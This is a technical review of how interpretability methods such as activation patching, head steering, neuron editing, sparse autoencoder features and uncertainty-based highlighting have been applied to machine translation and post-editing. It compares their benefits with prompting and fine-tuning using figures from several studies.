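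In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* (2021), Yin and colleagues asked professional translators which words they had used to resolve ambiguous pronouns. Their answers cover about 14,000 translations from English into French. The researchers compared these words with the words a translation model attended to, then added a training objective that rewarded the model for attending to the words the translators had marked. They reported that this improved the model's translation of ambiguous pronouns.

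This method relied mainly on the translators' annotations. Inspecting the model could show that its attention differed from the translators' choices, but only the translators could say where it ought to go. The method is also expensive to extend, since each new language or kind of ambiguity would need more annotation. Because attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses, closer agreement with the translators is not a benefit in itself, and the training can be judged only by the pronouns in the output.

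PECoRe, a method from Sarti's dissertation, traces how a model uses context without assuming that attention reveals it. It first looks for words in the translation that depend on the context, by comparing the model's probabilities with the earlier sentence, $p$, and without it, $q$. One common measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

$$\sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

If the model gives "elle" a probability of 0.8 and "il" 0.2 when it has the sentence about the chair, and the reverse when it does not, the divergence is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log 0.25, or about 0.83. This shows that "elle" depends on the context. The probabilities for "grince" (creaks), which does not depend on the context, would hardly change, so the divergence would be close to zero.

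The second step uses attribution to find which context words made the model choose "elle" over "il", its choice without context. If "chair" or "chaise" scores highest, the model has probably connected the pronoun to the right noun. If another feminine noun scores highest, the model got the pronoun right by luck and may fail on the next sentence, though an accuracy test would count both cases as correct.

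PECoRe showed that widely used multilingual models made gender agreement errors by linking a pronoun to the wrong noun. Some models also relied too heavily on their own translation of earlier sentences, which can carry a mistake forward. PECoRe does not correct these errors, so a developer would still need a remedy such as new training data. The developer would then have to show that PECoRe's diagnosis led to a better remedy than a plain list of mistranslated pronouns would have.

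Sarti and colleagues found a direct use for the method outside translation. Their adaptation, MIRAGE, identifies which retrieved documents influenced a language model's answer and cites them. The citations were at least as good as those the model produced when asked to cite its own sources.

The translation problem that Yin and colleagues addressed has changed. Developers once had to design special models to read more than one sentence, but a language model can now take the preceding paragraphs in its prompt. It can still link a pronoun to the wrong noun, so tracing how it uses context remains worthwhile.

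### Would trial and error have been enough?

Trial and error works well when there are few options. Twelve layers can be split between an encoder and a decoder in only eleven ways, if each gets at least one. Xu and colleagues needed about 30 hours to train each model, so they could have tested every split in two weeks. A probe that narrowed the choice would have saved them a few days. It would save far more time with a model that takes months to train, provided that results from a small model also held for the larger one.

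An encoder with 48 attention heads has about 280 trillion possible subsets of heads, too many to test, so choosing a subset requires some information about the model's internals. A numerical score for each head is enough. Descriptions of each head's function explain the result afterwards.

Many researchers take a similar view of interpretability as a whole. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 138 people who work on language technology. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. About 31% of respondents considered it unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest share among the five areas in the survey.

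The survey results are opinions, and the survey's definition of the field includes studies of how models behave as well as studies of their internals. Mosbach and colleagues also analysed citations and read several hundred papers. Interpretability papers are cited often, and a randomly chosen one from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. Many new methods built on interpretability findings, but the most influential work outside the field cited such findings without being driven by them.

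## Editing, steering and fine-tuning located parts of language models

Few developers can afford to train a large language model several times to compare designs, so most attempts to apply interpretability findings to these models start with one that is already trained. Researchers find the attention heads or neurons that matter for translation, then add to their output, switch them off or train them further. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning can do many of the same jobs, so nearly every study can compare its method with them.

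### Activation patching, from words to sentences

The search for the right heads often begins with activation patching, which gives each head $l$ a score. Let $c$ be an intact prompt, $\tilde{c}$ a spoiled version of it, $y$ the right answer and $\bar{a}^{(l)}(c)$ the head's average activity on intact prompts. The score is the rise in the log-probability of $y$ on the spoiled prompt when this average replaces the head's own activity:

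$$\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \tilde{c},\ a^{(l)}(\tilde{c}) \leftarrow \bar{a}^{(l)}(c)\big) - \log p(y \mid \tilde{c})$$

In a word-level example from Lasnier and colleagues, the right answer for "Yellow" is "Jaune". Suppose that "Jaune" has a probability of 0.02 on the spoiled prompt. If patching one head raises this to 0.30, the head scores log(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7. A head that raises it only to 0.021 scores 0.05 and probably has little to do with the task.

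For whole sentences, Lasnier and colleagues patched at the word where the predictions on the two prompts differed most. They measured the difference by KL divergence, as PECoRe does:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}, y_{<i})\big)$$

Measuring at the first word found mostly the same top heads, and only the smaller models were sensitive to the choice of position. One example translation in the prompt was also enough to find the heads.

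Lasnier and colleagues corrupted the prompts in two ways, which gave them one ranking of attention heads for the target language and another for meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, only 13% of the heads in the top 5% of at least one ranking were in the top 5% of both (a Jaccard index of 0.13).

### Steering Gemma without an instruction

To test whether these heads were enough to produce a translation, Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's activity over intact prompts and converted it into the vector the head would normally add to the running sum. They then gave the model only the source sentence, with no example and no mention of translation or any language. They added the vectors at the corresponding layers as the model generated each word.

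The test used 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in more than 200 languages. When 1% of the language heads and 1% of the meaning heads were steered, Gemma-3-12B translated at least as well as it did with a written instruction that named both languages.

Steering only one group of heads failed. When the target was French and only the meaning heads were steered, the model often translated English sentences correctly, but into Chinese or Spanish. Steering only the language heads always produced French, but sometimes the whole output was "Vrai" ("True").

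Lasnier and colleagues got matching results from ablation, in which they restored the written instruction and set the heads' output to zero. When they removed 1% of the language heads, translations from English mixed languages, and one sentence about the astronomer Aristarchus started in French and ended in English. Removing the meaning heads led to poor translations and repetition of the source. Removing random heads did not have these effects.

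Removing the language heads did much less damage to translation into English. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gemma writes English by default because of its training data, and that the language heads override this default, much as the gender heads seem to override a masculine default.

The language vectors can also be read as words. Passing the Portuguese vector through the model's final layer gave top words that included "Brazilian" and "Portugal", and the Swahili vector gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The meaning vectors gave a jumble of words in many scripts. A meaning vector from one language pair also worked with the language vector from another, so it seems to represent translation in general.

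### Is steering better than a one-line prompt?

These results are good evidence about how the model translates, but a user who wants a French translation can just ask for one. Steering requires access to the model's internals, and someone has to locate the heads and compute the vectors first. Steering also saves little computation, because the instruction it replaces is short.

Steering would save more tokens if it replaced example translations, since five examples take up perhaps a few hundred. With 1% of each group steered, Gemma-3-12B averaged 34.9 BLEU in the ten directions out of English. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 37.5, but that figure also covers the ten directions into English, which is generally easier, so the true gap could be smaller than 2.6 points. A comparison over the same directions would show whether steering can replace the five examples.

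Steering beat the written instruction by the widest margin on Gemma-3-270M, a model too small to follow instructions reliably. But this model averaged only 12 BLEU even with five examples, so it is an unlikely choice for translation.

The meaning vectors worked across languages except in Wolof, a West African language. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in writing Wolof at all, which steering can't fix. This may limit the vectors' usefulness for languages with few example translations.

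### Editing out wrong-language output and repetition

In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to correct specific errors by editing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which they tested on WMT 2023 data. Without examples in the prompt, the model wrote in the wrong language in 45.2% of translations from English to German and 32.7% from English to Chinese, but in less than 5% of those into English. Adding one example made this error rare, but in 0.2% to 1.5% of translations the model still repeated a phrase until the output ended. Chinese outputs with this repetition averaged 2 BLEU, compared with 29 for those without it.

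To reduce wrong-language output, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching to locate heads, then added the sum of those heads' average outputs to the model's eleventh layer. In Chinese-to-English translation, this reduced wrong-language output by 73% but also lowered BLEU by 37%. When the prompt contained an example, the edit made repetition almost six times as common.

They then refined the edit, reasoning that heads that recognise the target language should matter whatever the languages are. They kept only the heads that ranked highly in all four directions, and spread the vector evenly over them instead of adding it in one place. From English to German, the first version had removed 92% of the wrong-language output without improving BLEU. The refined version removed 86% and raised BLEU by 77%.

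Wang and colleagues report most results as percentage changes, which the next table converts into absolute figures. The table includes low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$.

| Direction | Wrong language: unedited | Wrong language: edited | BLEU: unedited | BLEU: edited | BLEU: one example | BLEU: five examples | BLEU: LoRA |
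|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 45.2% | 6.3% | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7% | 9.8% | 16.3 | 20.4 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| Chinese to English | 4.9% | 2.2% | 17.1 | 14.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 18.3 |
| German to English | 2.2% | 1.5% | 35.3 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 35.6 |

In every translation direction, the edited model scores lower than the unedited model does when given one example in its prompt. Readers can easily miss this because Wang and colleagues use the one-example scores as the starting point for their repetition experiments and compare the wrong-language edit only with five-example prompts and fine-tuning.

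Lasnier and colleagues later wrote that these vectors reduce wrong-language errors without improving translation quality. As a description of the scores this is too harsh, since BLEU rose sharply in both directions out of English. But the rise seems to come almost entirely from the change of language. Before editing, the German outputs with neither error averaged 21.9 BLEU, nearly the same as the edited model's overall 22.3. The error-free Chinese outputs averaged 25.3, well above the edited model's 20.4. The edit therefore moved more sentences into the right language, but the average translation was no better than the ones that had been in the right language all along. (This comparison is rough, because the sentences that caused errors may have been harder to translate.)

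To reduce repetition, Wang and colleagues switched off neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They used integrated gradients to look for neurons that contributed to a phrase when the model repeated it but not when the model first wrote it, and switched off only those that turned up in every translation direction.

| Direction | Repetition before | Editing | Five examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
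| English to German | 1.41% | −28% | +15% | −74% | −26% |
| English to Chinese | 1.46% | −19% | −17% | −10% | +23% |
| Chinese to English | 0.35% | −26% | −14% | +6% | −23% |
| German to English | 0.18% | −39% | 0% | −78% | +22% |

Editing was the only method that reduced repetition in all four translation directions, and it changed BLEU by less than 1%. LoRA removed far more repetition between German and English, but it lowered BLEU by 9% from German to English. The edit compares well with the other methods on this narrow error, but its absolute effect is small. In a thousand translations from German, it would reduce repetitions from about two to about one. Giving the model five examples raised BLEU by 1.5% to 4%, so that would still be the better choice for overall quality, and a developer could combine it with the edit.

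### Fine-tuning only the crucial heads

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, located a set of attention heads and used them to decide which parameters to train. They found the heads by path patching, a stricter form of activation patching. The intact prompt contained an English word such as "cloud" and the label for Chinese, and the corrupted prompt replaced the label with "Nothing".

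Path patching runs the intact prompt and gives one head the activity it has on the spoiled prompt. It also holds all the other heads at their intact values. The change can then reach the output only through the running sum and the feed-forward blocks, so later heads can't compensate for it or pass it on. The effect is the relative change in the right word's logit $y$, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities:

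$$\delta = \frac{\tilde{y} - y}{y}$$

If the logit falls from 20 to 18, the effect is −10%. Zhang and colleagues averaged each head's effects over many words and counted the head as crucial if the average was larger than 1% in either direction.

In Llama 2 7B, fewer than 5% of the heads met this test. Most were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads. Switching off the crucial heads sharply reduced the accuracy of word translation from English to Chinese, while switching off random heads changed it by no more than about 2%.

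The exact list of heads depends on the method. Lasnier and colleagues examined the same model with whole sentences, and their language heads included four of Zhang and colleagues' top five. This overlap makes sense, because replacing the label for Chinese removes the information about the target language. But the remaining head, which Zhang and colleagues ranked as most important, had almost no effect on sentences.

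Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on human translations in three ways, updating all the parameters, only the crucial heads, or randomly chosen components with as many parameters as the crucial heads. The table shows BLEU scores on the 2023 and 2024 WMT test data.

| Direction | Untrained | All parameters | Crucial heads | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
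| German to English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Russian to English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 |
| English to Chinese | 17.0 | 30.3 | 30.7 | 26.4 |
| English to German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
| English to Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

Training only the crucial heads worked about as well as training the whole model, and slightly better for translation into English. The English-to-Chinese score of 30.7 is doubtful because another table in the study gives it as 27.6.

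Fine-tuning random components produces a large part of the improvement in most directions, for example 7.7 of the 12.3 points from German to English. Fine-tuning the crucial heads instead adds another 4 to 5 points in every direction (about 1 from English to Chinese if the lower figure is right). By Kocmi and colleagues' thresholds, readers would notice a gain of 4 to 5 points between two versions of the same system. This is the clearest case in the translation literature where training a located component works better than training a random one.

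Training only the crucial heads was also about twice as fast as full training, at 33 examples per second compared with 17. Full training on translation into English lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 45.9 to 42.6, while training the crucial heads left it at 46.0. Training random components didn't lower the score either, so the model kept its general knowledge because the training changed few parameters, regardless of which ones.

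The study's headline figure is 64 heads, but its main results list 270 million trained parameters, which matches 128 heads. The difference between 64 and 128 heads mattered little in a separate Chinese-to-English test, where training 64 heads gave 21.3 BLEU and training 128 gave 21.1. Training only eight heads gave 18.7, which was still better than training random components with about 16 times as many parameters.

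Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with LoRA, the usual choice for developers who want to train few parameters. A rank-16 LoRA adapter on the four attention matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers has about 17 million parameters, the same number as the eight heads in the smallest set they tried.

Matching full fine-tuning is also less impressive than it sounds, because LoRA can do better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the same model and no examples in the prompt, LoRA beat full fine-tuning in three of four translation directions, scoring 27.1 BLEU against 19.6 from English to German. Their training and test data differed from Zhang and colleagues', so the two studies don't show whether fine-tuning the crucial heads would beat LoRA.

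Finding the heads also takes computation, since path patching needs a separate run for each of the model's 1,024 heads on each prompt. But one search can serve several languages. Zhang and colleagues also trained only the heads that were crucial for English to Chinese and tested the model on translation between English and Czech or Japanese. The results were again close to those of full fine-tuning. From English to Czech, training these heads gave a score of 20.8 BLEU, compared with 20.2 for training all parameters and 15.8 for training random components. The set of crucial heads changed little after fine-tuning, but it shifted when the researchers continued the model's general pre-training, so a developer who does that would have to search again.

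### Giving each language its own neurons

Researchers can use neurons to guide training in a similar way. *Neuron Specialization* (Tan, Wu and Monz, 2024) studies encoder-decoder models that translate many languages. In these models, learning one language can make translation of another worse, which is called interference. A common remedy is to add adapters, small extra modules for each language pair, but these make the model larger.

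Tan and colleagues looked for a division of labour that the model had already developed. In their models, a feed-forward neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so it is clearly off or on. For each translation direction, they counted the sentences in which each neuron $i$ was on, $a_i$, and selected the most active neurons until the selected set $S$ covered a share $k$ of the total:

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i \ge k \sum_i a_i$$

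If five neurons have counts of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1, a threshold of 95% selects the first three.

The selected sets of neurons reflected how languages are related. Arabic and Hebrew shared many neurons in the decoder despite their different scripts, and Maltese overlapped with the Romance languages, from which it has borrowed many words. The sets became more alike from layer to layer in the encoder, as if the model were moving towards a common representation of meaning, and less alike in the decoder.

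The researchers then continued the training with a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each selected neuron and a 0 for the others:

$$\text{FFN}(H) = \text{ReLU}\big(H\,(m \odot W_1)\big)\,W_2$$

Here $H$ holds the vectors that enter the feed-forward block, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the block's two weight matrices, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The mask removes unselected neurons, so a German sentence pair updates only the columns of $W_1$ for German's neurons. The model uses the same mask when it translates.

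They tested this on eight languages with 89,000 to 169,000 sentence pairs each. LaSS, an earlier method, also gives each language pair its own part of the network, but it finds that part by fine-tuning the model on the pair and then pruning it. The table shows the average change in BLEU compared with the ordinary multilingual model.

| Method | Added parameters | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
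| Adapters for each language pair | 67% | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| LaSS | none | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Neuron specialisation | none | +1.7 | +0.3 |

Neuron specialisation improved translation into English for all eight languages, by 1.2 to 2.1 points, and on average it beat both rival methods without making the model larger. Judging by Kocmi and colleagues' data, readers would probably notice the average gain of 1.7 points. The method also beat LaSS by half a point, which is some evidence that the neurons' natural activity is a good guide to which ones matter for each language. For translation out of English, the gain was too small to matter, and adapters did slightly better.

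The model in this test was small and often translated poorly, with a BLEU score of 9.9 into Polish before the extra training. Tan and colleagues also report consistent gains in a larger experiment with 30 languages and 61 million sentence pairs. The method would need some adaptation for current language models, because many use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so "on" and "off" are not well defined.

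### Steering a translator's style

A literary translator's style is much harder to describe in a prompt than a target language is. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) therefore tested steering on style, where it has a better chance of outperforming prompting. The figures below come from the 2025 version of their study.

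They used seven novels, including *Pinocchio* and *Crime and Punishment*, each with two published English translations. For every novel and model, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two human translations from each other and from the model's. The classifiers were right 86% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. People find such differences much harder to detect. Two annotators judged whether paragraphs from *Pinocchio* were translated by a person or a machine, and they were right only about 60% of the time.

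### Sparse autoencoder features

A vector inside a language model has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the vector $z$ as a much longer list of features $h$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big((z - b_{\text{dec}})\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad z^* = h\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

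Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to make $z^*$ close to $z$ while using few features. Each feature is active in few situations, so it often corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

Suppose the model's vector has only two entries, (1.2, 1.6). If the autoencoder has a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can describe the vector as that feature alone at strength 2. If the feature stands for old-fashioned wording, raising its strength to 3 changes the vector to (1.8, 2.4) and should make the output more old-fashioned.

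Scalena and colleagues looked for the features that set one translator apart. They gave the model some prompts with examples by that translator, and others with machine translations or examples by a second translator. They recorded which features were active in a middle layer at the end of each prompt, and selected the 40 most informative about the kind of prompt. Then, while the model translated new paragraphs without examples, they raised the features typical of the chosen translator to their usual level and lowered those typical of the alternative.

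They compared this with several other methods, each using 20 example translations. In one, GPT-4o wrote a description of the style from the examples, and this was added to the prompt. Another put all 20 examples in the prompt. Simple steering added the average difference between the model's activity on the two kinds of prompt. ReFT trained a small change to the activity of one layer. The style score in the table is the probability, in percent, that the classifier gave to the chosen translator.

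| Method | Gemma 2 2B: style | COMET | Gemma 2 9B: style | COMET | Llama 3.1 8B: style | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 10 | 69 | 8 | 71 | 8 | 70 |
| Description of the style | 20 | 69 | 23 | 73 | 30 | 70 |
| 20 examples | 24 | 69 | 31 | 73 | 32 | 73 |
| Simple steering | 22 | 67 | 24 | 70 | 36 | 70 |
| ReFT | 22 | 70 | 34 | 67 | 38 | 70 |
| Autoencoder features | 27 | 69 | 35 | 73 | 33 | 72 |

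Using the autoencoder features gave style scores 1 to 4 points higher than using 20 examples, with COMET scores that were equal or one point lower. On Llama, simple steering and ReFT came closer to the translator's style but lost about two COMET points. Scalena and colleagues had an autoencoder for only one of Llama's layers, which may not have been the best one to use.

The style scores depend entirely on the classifier, which proved unreliable under strong steering. When the researchers steered at 30 times the strength used for these results, the classifier's rating for human-like style approached 100% in some languages, although much of the output was nonsense. The COMET scores rule out a collapse of that kind at normal strength, but they don't show that a reader would recognise the translator. People could barely tell human paragraphs from machine ones, so they may not notice a rise from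 31 to 35 on the classifier's scale.

The more reliable benefit is a shorter prompt. Sarti's dissertation describes the method as comparable to prompting with examples, but without the extra computation that long contexts require. If a paragraph and its translation take 150 tokens together, 20 examples add 3,000 tokens to every request. Neither Sarti nor Scalena and colleagues report how much time the method saves. A service that translates a whole novel could also process the examples once and store the result, which would reduce the saving. Training an autoencoder, however, takes a lot of computation, and the researchers chose their models partly because free autoencoders already existed for them.

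A written description of the style also keeps the prompt fairly short, but steering with autoencoder features scored 3 to 12 points higher. Steering would therefore be a reasonable choice for a publisher with an open model and a ready-made autoencoder.

It is less clear how much interpretation was involved. Scalena and colleagues selected the 40 features by a statistical score and left interpreting them to later work. They did find that steering and examples affect the model in similar ways. A probe trained only on prompts with examples could also distinguish successful steering from failed steering. In Gemma 2 2B, it detected the change in 94% of the cases where steering produced a human style and in 7% of those where steering failed.

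### Better translations, lower costs or understanding only

Of these methods, neuron specialisation has the strongest evidence of producing better translations than its rivals, though only into English. Switching off repetition neurons was the most consistent fix for one rare error, but it did not improve translations overall.

Training the crucial heads took half as long as full fine-tuning and gave translations that were about as good, but it may not save time over LoRA. Steering with autoencoder features also brought a saving, since it roughly matched prompting with 20 examples while using a much shorter prompt.

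Steering Gemma's language and meaning heads has so far improved understanding of the model but brought no practical benefit, because a written instruction works as well. Wang and colleagues' edit to reduce wrong-language output had the same limitation, since a single example in the prompt outperformed it. In both cases, a short prompt could express what the researchers wanted the model to do. Internal methods did better where the alternative was a long prompt or expensive training.

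## Showing likely errors to professional translators

Professional translators often start from machine output and correct it, which is called post-editing. A model's uncertainty might help them by showing where errors are likely. Post-editors need a score for each word, whereas detecting hallucinations takes only one score per sentence.

### From uncertainty to a highlight

The simplest score is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. But a correct word can be improbable just because it has several good synonyms. Monte Carlo dropout offers another score. If the model rates the same finished translation $T$ times under dropout, every word gets the surprisals $s_1, \dots, s_T$, and their variance measures the model's uncertainty about that word:

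$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t-\bar{s}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average surprisal. Suppose a model has translated "Das Zimmer ist klein" as "The chamber is big". "Chamber" is old-fashioned but acceptable, while "big" is wrong. These are invented probabilities from four runs:

| Word | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average surprisal | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
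| chamber | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.31 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| big | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.02 |

By surprisal alone, "chamber" is the most suspicious word. By variance, it is "big".

Turning these scores into highlights requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 highlights only "big", while 0.01 also highlights "chamber". The best threshold varies between models and languages, so researchers can take translations that people have already corrected and choose the threshold whose highlights best match the corrections.

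### Probability and attention as signs of quality

Fomicheva and colleagues laid the groundwork for showing translators likely errors in 2020, but they scored whole sentences and left individual words to later work. Professional translators rated translations in six language pairs from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated how well each signal correlated with the ratings.

Their attention signal was entropy, which is high when the decoder spreads its attention over many source words. They expected high entropy to indicate a poor translation. The table shows correlations for four of the language pairs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The trained estimator learned from 7,000 rated translations per pair.

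| Signal | Sinhala to English | Estonian to English | Romanian to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Average log-probability under dropout | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Attention entropy, all heads | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Attention entropy, best head | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Trained estimator | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

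Dropout improved on plain log-probability for all six language pairs and came close to the trained estimator for most of them. Attention averaged over all heads did much worse. A single well-chosen head did better than the average, but finding it requires human ratings, which the method was meant to avoid. Fomicheva and colleagues point out that words in different languages don't match one to one, so a decoder may spread its attention even when it translates correctly.

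One example shows why scores for single words are useful. Two translations from Estonian had ratings of 62 and 1 but almost the same average log-probability (−0.50 and −0.48). The bad translation combined very probable function words with improbable content words, and the average hid this difference.

### Testing the signals in 12 translation directions

*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation Through the Lens of Annotators* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared word-level signals on the output of three models: the encoder-decoders mBART-50 and NLLB, and the large language model Aya 23. The trained detector was XCOMET. The table shows average precision, which should be compared with each model's chance level.

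| Signal | mBART-50 | NLLB | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Variance under dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| Attention entropy, all heads | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| XCOMET-XXL, default labels | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET-XXL, confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Variance under dropout, which requires no training on human annotations, did at least as well as XCOMET's default labels. But those labels indicate only whether a word is an error and how severe it is. In mBART-50's Italian translations, the post-editor had changed 51% to 60% of the words XCOMET marked, but XCOMET found only 26% to 32% of the changed words.

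Sarti and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with XCOMET's own probabilities, adding up those for minor, major and critical errors. If XCOMET gives a word a 0.55 probability of being correct, the word is unmarked by default, but its error score is 0.45, so a lower threshold would mark it. With these scores, XCOMET clearly beat every internal signal. It had appeared to tie with them only because the earlier comparison used its labels.

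The researchers also couldn't use the dropout method on Aya 23, the only large language model in the study, because it has no dropout layers. The best remaining internal signal, output entropy, scored 0.10, compared with 0.16 for XCOMET.

### When annotators disagree

All these scores depend on whose corrections count as the truth. For NLLB, six translators per language corrected the output. In the Italian translation of "So why is it that people jump through extra hoops to install Google Maps?", "jump through extra hoops" became "fare un salto in più", literally "make one more jump". One translator changed "salto" to "passaggio" (step), another used the idiom "fanno i salti mortali" (they do somersaults), and a third rewrote most of the sentence. Variance under dropout was highest for the first part of "salto".

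When Sarti and colleagues used only one translator's corrections, the confidence intervals of the better methods largely overlapped, so a different translator could have changed the ranking. They then scored each word by how many translators had changed it. Every method's correlation with this count rose as they added translators. Dropout variance, which measures the model's uncertainty, improved faster than the other good methods and overtook XCOMET's default labels. The model's uncertainty thus seems to reflect how widely people agree that a word needs changing.

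People also detect errors imperfectly by this standard. One translator's edits predicted those of the other five with an average F1 score of 0.41, compared with 0.37 for XCOMET's confidence scores and 0.34 for dropout variance.

### Quality scores and working speed

A better detection score doesn't necessarily save a translator time. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) found that even the standard quality metrics are poor guides to productivity. In the study, 18 professional translators, three for each of six languages, worked on the same English texts, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting output from Google Translate or mBART-50. The speed-up in the table is the median gain over translating from scratch. The COMET scores come from an older version of the metric, which has a different scale.

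| Into | Google: BLEU | COMET | Speed-up | mBART-50: BLEU | COMET | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 34.1 | 0.74 | 84% | 17.0 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Dutch | 29.1 | 0.67 | 119% | 22.6 | 0.53 | 61% |
| Italian | 32.8 | 0.78 | 96% | 24.4 | 0.65 | 95% |
| Turkish | 35.0 | 1.00 | 34% | 18.8 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Ukrainian | 31.1 | 0.76 | 71% | 21.9 | 0.59 | 14% |
| Vietnamese | 45.1 | 0.72 | 32% | 34.7 | 0.61 | 23% |

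For Google Translate, Vietnamese had the highest BLEU score and the smallest speed-up, while Dutch had the lowest BLEU and COMET scores and the largest speed-up. Within each language, the system with the higher scores saved more time, but the size of the difference varied widely. In Italian, Google scored 8.4 BLEU points higher but saved almost no extra time, while a similar lead in Ukrainian came with a speed-up of 71% instead of 14%. The metrics could therefore be used to choose the better system for a language, but not to predict how much time it would save.

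Translators' impressions were unreliable too. Four of the 18 felt that post-editing was slower than translating from scratch, although all of them had worked faster with it.

Better raw output doesn't always lead to a better finished text. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), DeepL's raw translations scored highest, but after editing, Systran's scored slightly higher than DeepL's.

### Four kinds of highlighting in QE4PE

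Testing whether highlights help requires watching people use them. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) observed 42 professional translators using highlights, half working in Italian and half in Dutch. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts that NLLB had translated from English.

Only 24 of the 42 took part in the main comparison. Six others had corrected the texts beforehand to provide the human-marked errors, and the remaining 12 judged the results. The 24 were divided among four conditions:

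- no highlights
- highlights from XCOMET, the trained detector
- highlights from NLLB's own uncertainty, measured by variance under dropout
- highlights on words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed

Each condition had three translators per language, one from each of three groups based on speed in a trial task. The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the texts, such as a missing negation or swapped numbers.

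The next table shows the main results. The judges checked 148 text segments. The error counts are averages per translator, with major errors in brackets. Before editing, the same segments contained 150 errors (55 major) in Italian and 134 (39 major) in Dutch.

| Measure | No highlights | Trained detector | Model's uncertainty | Human-marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text changed, Italian | 5% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
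| Text changed, Dutch | 14% | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Errors left, Italian | 98 (19) | 99 (28) | 119 (42) | 44 (6) |
| Errors left, Dutch | 101 (24) | 134 (30) | 84 (18) | 120 (32) |
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 62% | 100% | 65% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 60% | 60% | 63% |

### Speed and edits

No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster. Speed depended much more on the translator, and those who were fast in the trial stayed fast in every condition. Sarti and colleagues write that highlights significantly sped up the Italian translators, but in their statistical model of editing time, the coefficients for Italian with highlights are positive, which would normally mean slower work.

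They also compared each translator's speed with highlights to that translator's speed on a later task without them. With highlights, two-thirds were slower on biomedical texts, taking up to twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts, working up to three times as fast. Translators may have to look up the right terminology for a highlighted medical term, whereas they can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post. However, the later task used different texts, and only two of them were biomedical.

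When they saw highlights, Italian translators changed more than twice as much text, while Dutch translators changed about a third less. The researchers suggest cultural factors, but each group had three people, so personal habits could explain some of the difference.

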